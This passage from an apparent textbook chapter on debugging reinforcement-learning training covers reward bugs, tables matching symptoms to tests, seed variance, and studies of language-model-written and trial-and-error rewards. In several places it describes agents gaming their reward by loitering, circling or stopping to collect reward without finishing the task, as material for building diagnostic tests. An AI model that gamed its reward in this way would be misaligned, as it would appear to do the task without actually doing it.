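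A tenfold increase in the delivery bonus would have changed nothing, and removing the door reward would have left the learner with no reward. The designer corrects the order of the two operations, leaves the reward unchanged and trains policies from five new seeds. Three reach success rates of 91, 88 and 93 percent, while in the other two the robot stays at the kerb.

Restoring the fall penalty has exposed a second problem. Without the penalty, a clumsy robot could try to cross without losing reward. Now a robot that succeeds 40 percent of the time averages 0.4 × 10.2 − 0.6 × 10 = −1.9 per attempt, and in some runs it stops trying to cross before it improves. At 90 percent success, an attempt would average 8.2, so the reward still favours crossing for a skilled robot.

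The designer keeps the reward and lets the robot practise on a narrower road for the first 200,000 steps. Five new seeds all succeed. If the true success rate per seed were still three in five, all five would succeed 8 percent of the time, so the designer runs five more. Those succeed too, and at the old rate all ten would succeed only 0.6 percent of the time. The designer concludes that the storage code caused the hovering and that early failures caused the later waiting. The practice road would not have fixed the original run, because the bonus would still have been missing.

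### Matching symptoms to tests

Most symptoms fit more than one cause, so the most useful test is the one whose result would differ between them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises, strict success stays flat | The reward favours loitering or partial work, or the grader rejects finished work | Compare the logged returns of a scripted solution and a loitering script |
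| Return and success are flat from the start | The policy never succeeds, or the updates have no effect | Train on a trivially easy task and log how much the weights change |
| Raising the bonus tenfold changes nothing | The policy never reaches the bonus, or the code clips or loses it | Read the reward that reaches the learner after a scripted success |
| Success rises, then collapses | Unstable updates or a training-inference mismatch | Log the difference between the engines, then rerun with only the sampling engine or the learning rate changed |
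| Training success is high, strict success is low | A looser reward, harder test scenarios or a different input format | Score the same episodes by both criteria, then compare the exact inputs |
| Some seeds succeed and others fail | Learning gets stuck early | Keep the reward and change exploration or the learner |
| Success falls when the machines are busy | Timeouts count as failures | Rerun the timed-out attempts with generous limits |

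Verma provides a longer guide for language models, which pairs each symptom with a first check. For a reward stuck at zero, he looks for silent groups and checks whether the code extracts answers correctly. He also notes that if unparseable outputs are common in evaluation but absent in training, the training and evaluation programs are probably formatting the prompt differently.

He also suggests alarm levels, including an entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps and a distance of more than about 0.5 between the policy and its starting model. He reports that such signals appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. He calls the levels starting points, and they are best treated as one practitioner's experience with small budgets. Because the book is organised around runs that broke, it is a poor guide to how often healthy runs reach the same levels. The absence of alarms is also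 weak evidence that a run is healthy, since two common measures missed the early decline in the zero-mismatch comparison.

Verma's corrections to his results are a good reason to repeat experiments with different seeds. He first credited one number format with a 6.7-point advantage on a 30-problem mathematics test, based on a single seed. Over four seeds, that format was 2.5 points behind. He also replaced a score of 0.470 with 0.173 after discovering that another experiment had contaminated the higher figure. He notes that with 30 problems, the margin of error is about 18 points either way.

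### Diagnoses stated as predictions

FARL automates much of this work. It uses language models to propose the policy's observations, the reward, the learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings. When training fails, it records its explanation, a competing one, the component to change, the expected effect of the change and a result that would count against its explanation.

In the paper's example, a policy touches an object but rarely moves it towards the target. The reward may favour approaching the object without keeping hold of it. If so, a better reward should lead to longer holds. Alternatively, the observations may make the target's position hard to use, in which case better observations should lead to more movement towards the target. Because these predictions differ, a test can favour one explanation before any policy completes the task.

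Logging stages of the task makes such predictions possible. Jin and colleagues compared FARL with Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes reward functions. In a five-by-five grid, an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and walk to an exit. Without access to the task's standard reward, Eureka's agent picked up the key in 88.0 percent of episodes and opened the door in 84.8 percent, but never reached the exit, while FARL's agent reached it in every episode.

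If the log had recorded only completions, Eureka's agent would have scored zero, the same as an agent that never moved. The stage counts show that Eureka's agent failed after the door, but not whether the reward or the learner was at fault, because Eureka searched only over rewards.

Another comparison on this task varied the learning algorithm but kept the reward, the observations and the type of exploration fixed. PPO learnt to finish on one of five seeds, for an average success rate of 20 percent, while A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method, did so on all five, for an average of 100 percent. A designer who had tried only PPO could easily have discarded a reward that worked.

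The comparison changed four settings along with the algorithm, including the weight on the entropy bonus, which was about 93 times larger in the PPO runs, so it does not show that A2C is the better algorithm. It does show that the reward was not solely to blame, but not whether the difference came from the algorithm, those settings, or both.

Early scores were also unreliable, which limits what a designer can learn from short runs. One PPO design reached the exit in 79.9 percent of training episodes after 75,000 steps but in only 5.2 percent by 300,000. An A2C design began at 8.0 percent and reached 99.5 percent by 150,000 steps. Stopping every run at 75,000 steps could have favoured the PPO design, which later failed.

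With the simulated hand, policies could reach and lift the object but often failed to carry it to the target. FARL predicted that removing seven of the 111 numbers the policy observed would help. With everything else fixed, the carrying rate was 38.4 percent without those numbers and 60.1 percent with them, so FARL marked the prediction as false and kept all 111.

That was a reasonable decision, but it is weak evidence that the seven numbers help. Final success differed by less than 6 points in two of the three seeds and by 62 points in the third. FARL's standard for accepting a prediction is also lenient. It requires at least two matched pairs, a better average, and an improvement in more than half of the pairs. Even if a change had no effect, at least two of three pairs would improve about half the time, and requiring a better average would rule out only some of those cases.

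Jin and colleagues also tested a version of FARL that had neither detailed evidence about failures nor a memory of past experiments. It never completed the key-and-door task. But its search used 17.8 million training steps, compared with 72.8 million for the full system, so the missing evidence and memory may not be the only reasons it failed.

### How much the diagnosis contributes

A second study allows a closer look at whether diagnosis itself improves rewards. Wang and colleagues, whose language models wrote rewards for grid puzzles, had the model revise each reward up to three times. Before each revision, they trained an agent for 500 episodes and applied fixed rules to the results:

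| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| The agent may be collecting reward without finishing | Average reward above 0.5 and success below 20 percent |
| The added reward may be too weak | Average reward below 0.1 and success below 10 percent |
| Learning may have stalled | Success between 10 and 70 percent, with less than 5 points of improvement, after more than 1,000 episodes |

The first rule targets rewards like the 0.02 per forward step that taught an agent to walk in circles. Just over 25 forward steps bring the total reward above 0.5. The last rule could never apply in the grid puzzles because the trial runs were too short.

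The procedure worked best in a sequence of revisions to the reward for the larger key-and-door puzzle. The model's first reward gave the agent 0.01 for every step it held the key, and the agent succeeded in 29 percent of trial episodes. The next two versions reached 67 and 78 percent. The final version dropped the repeated reward and penalised long periods without movement. After full training, the agent succeeded 99 percent of the time.

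Over ten seeds, average success on this puzzle rose from 2.3 percent without any added reward to 97.6 percent after revision. Wang and colleagues then tested how much of that gain came from the diagnosis:

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 2.3% |
| Goal reward only, with training extended to match the revision budget | 4.7% |
| Model's first attempt | 58.3% |
| Revised using success and reward figures alone | 68.6% |
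| Revised using those figures and a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% |
| Best of three independent attempts | 92.3% |
| Revised with the full diagnosis | 97.6% |

Extra training explains very little of the gain. The general list of mistakes may explain much of it, since the 10-point difference between using that list and using the full diagnosis is well within the noise. Writing three rewards and keeping the best one did nearly as well without any diagnosis.

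In a stricter comparison, the first attempt and the revisions used the same instructions and list of mistakes. Across three language models and two puzzles, revision raised average success in five of six cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With one of these models, Wang and colleagues also generated two rewards, revised the better one twice and kept the best of all four. This method used as many model calls and training episodes as diagnosis, but no diagnostic warnings. It scored 98.4 percent on the key-and-door puzzle, compared with 94.6 percent for diagnosis, although that difference could also be due to chance.

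Some warnings did harm. On a puzzle with a corridor of rooms, removing the warning about collecting reward without succeeding raised success from 71 to 100 percent in a small test with three seeds. False alarms were worse in simulated running and hopping, because those tasks have no success signal and the program recorded success as zero while the average reward was around 2,000. The warning therefore appeared every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

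For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the reward was probably not the main problem. With its standard reward, the robot's average return was 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. The revision procedure also used 1,600 episodes in total but reached only 525. Wang and colleagues replaced the faulty warning with a check on whether the return was rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms, but the new procedure did no better than the standard reward. A warning should therefore prompt a test, such as training for longer, before anyone changes the reward.

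### When no single verdict is right

Sometimes the reward and the learner are both at fault. Suppose a better reward alone raises success from 3 to 5 percent, a better learner alone raises it to 8 percent, and the two together raise it to 85 percent. Someone who tested each change separately would reject both. Testing all four combinations shows that each change helps far more when the other is also made.

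Jin and colleagues' results for the simulated hand show such a dependence between observations and settings. Under one group of SAC settings, average success was 57.6 percent with the seven extra numbers and 35.3 percent without them. Under the next group, it was 97.1 percent with them and 90.9 percent without. The reward was the same in all four cases, but the gap shrank from 22 points to 6, so the apparent value of the extra numbers depended on how well the learner was working.

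Wang and colleagues extended this design to five rewards, each with the same five seeds, for 25 runs per task. On the key-and-door puzzle, they attributed 96 percent of the variation in success to the choice of reward. On the Hopper robot task, the reward accounted for only 7 percent of the variation and the seed for 30 percent, with the rest coming from interactions and noise. These estimates are rough, particularly for Hopper, where the reward's share could plausibly be from 0 to 63 percent. They still suggest improving the reward for the puzzle and working on training for the robot.

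A change meant to isolate one cause can introduce another, as when the potential-based reward made the dual-arm task harder. In such cases, reporting which combinations worked is more accurate than naming a single cause.

### Checking a repair

A new reward changes the scale of the return, so a higher return after a repair doesn't show that the policy improved. The designer needs to score the old and new policies with the same evaluator, keeping the success criterion, test scenarios and time limits unchanged. FARL sets its evaluator and its definitions of intermediate stages before the search begins. If the evaluator itself was faulty, the designer should rescore the old policy with the corrected version before comparing the two policies.

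Making one change at a time keeps the result interpretable. It also helps to confirm that the change took effect. FARL checks the code and settings that each run used, and if these did not change between runs, it treats the comparison as unresolved. If two changes work only in combination, the designer can test each one with and without the other.

Retraining a repair with new random seeds guards against choosing it because of a lucky run. After FARL had selected its design for the key-and-door task, Jin and colleagues trained it with five new seeds, and all five runs succeeded. The 97.1 percent result for the simulated hand is less reliable, because that design was selected partly on the basis of the same evaluations that produced the result.

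A repair also needs to be tested by training a new policy from scratch, because a policy that already behaves well can keep doing so under a reward that could not train a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this with rewards learnt from simulated preferences between pairs of short recordings. They trained a simulated running robot while learning its reward, then froze the reward and trained new policies on it. Giving the original policy more training steps between rounds of feedback made it run better but made the new policies worse.

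McKinney and colleagues suggest that the well-trained robot produced too few recordings of poor running, so the reward gave untrained policies little guidance. The new policies used the same algorithm as the original, so a change of algorithm cannot explain the failure. The experiments were small and used learned rewards, but the same test is useful for a hand-written reward that a designer has adjusted while watching one policy improve.

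Training a second learning algorithm on the repaired reward tests whether the repair depends on the first algorithm. Knox and colleagues found trial-and-error reward tuning throughout their sample of driving research but knew of no study of its consequences. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) later found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well with that algorithm but can do poorly with another.

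They found similar overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards. The experts tended to judge how good each action was in each state, although the learner maximises the total reward over an episode. Someone thinking this way might reasonably give a robot a small reward for each step it stands near the door, without noticing how much that reward adds up to over 80 steps.

The second learner should be more capable than the first where possible, because a reward that works with a small network can fail with a larger one, as Pan and colleagues found with the car that stopped on the ramp. In some of their tasks, behaviour changed suddenly once agents passed a certain capability level. If the second learner fails, the scripted policies can again help find the cause. The reward is probably at fault if the learner loiters and earns more than the scripted solution. If it earns less, it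 may need different settings.

Others can repeat these checks only if they know exactly what the original run used. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and length of a time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers for the missing details.
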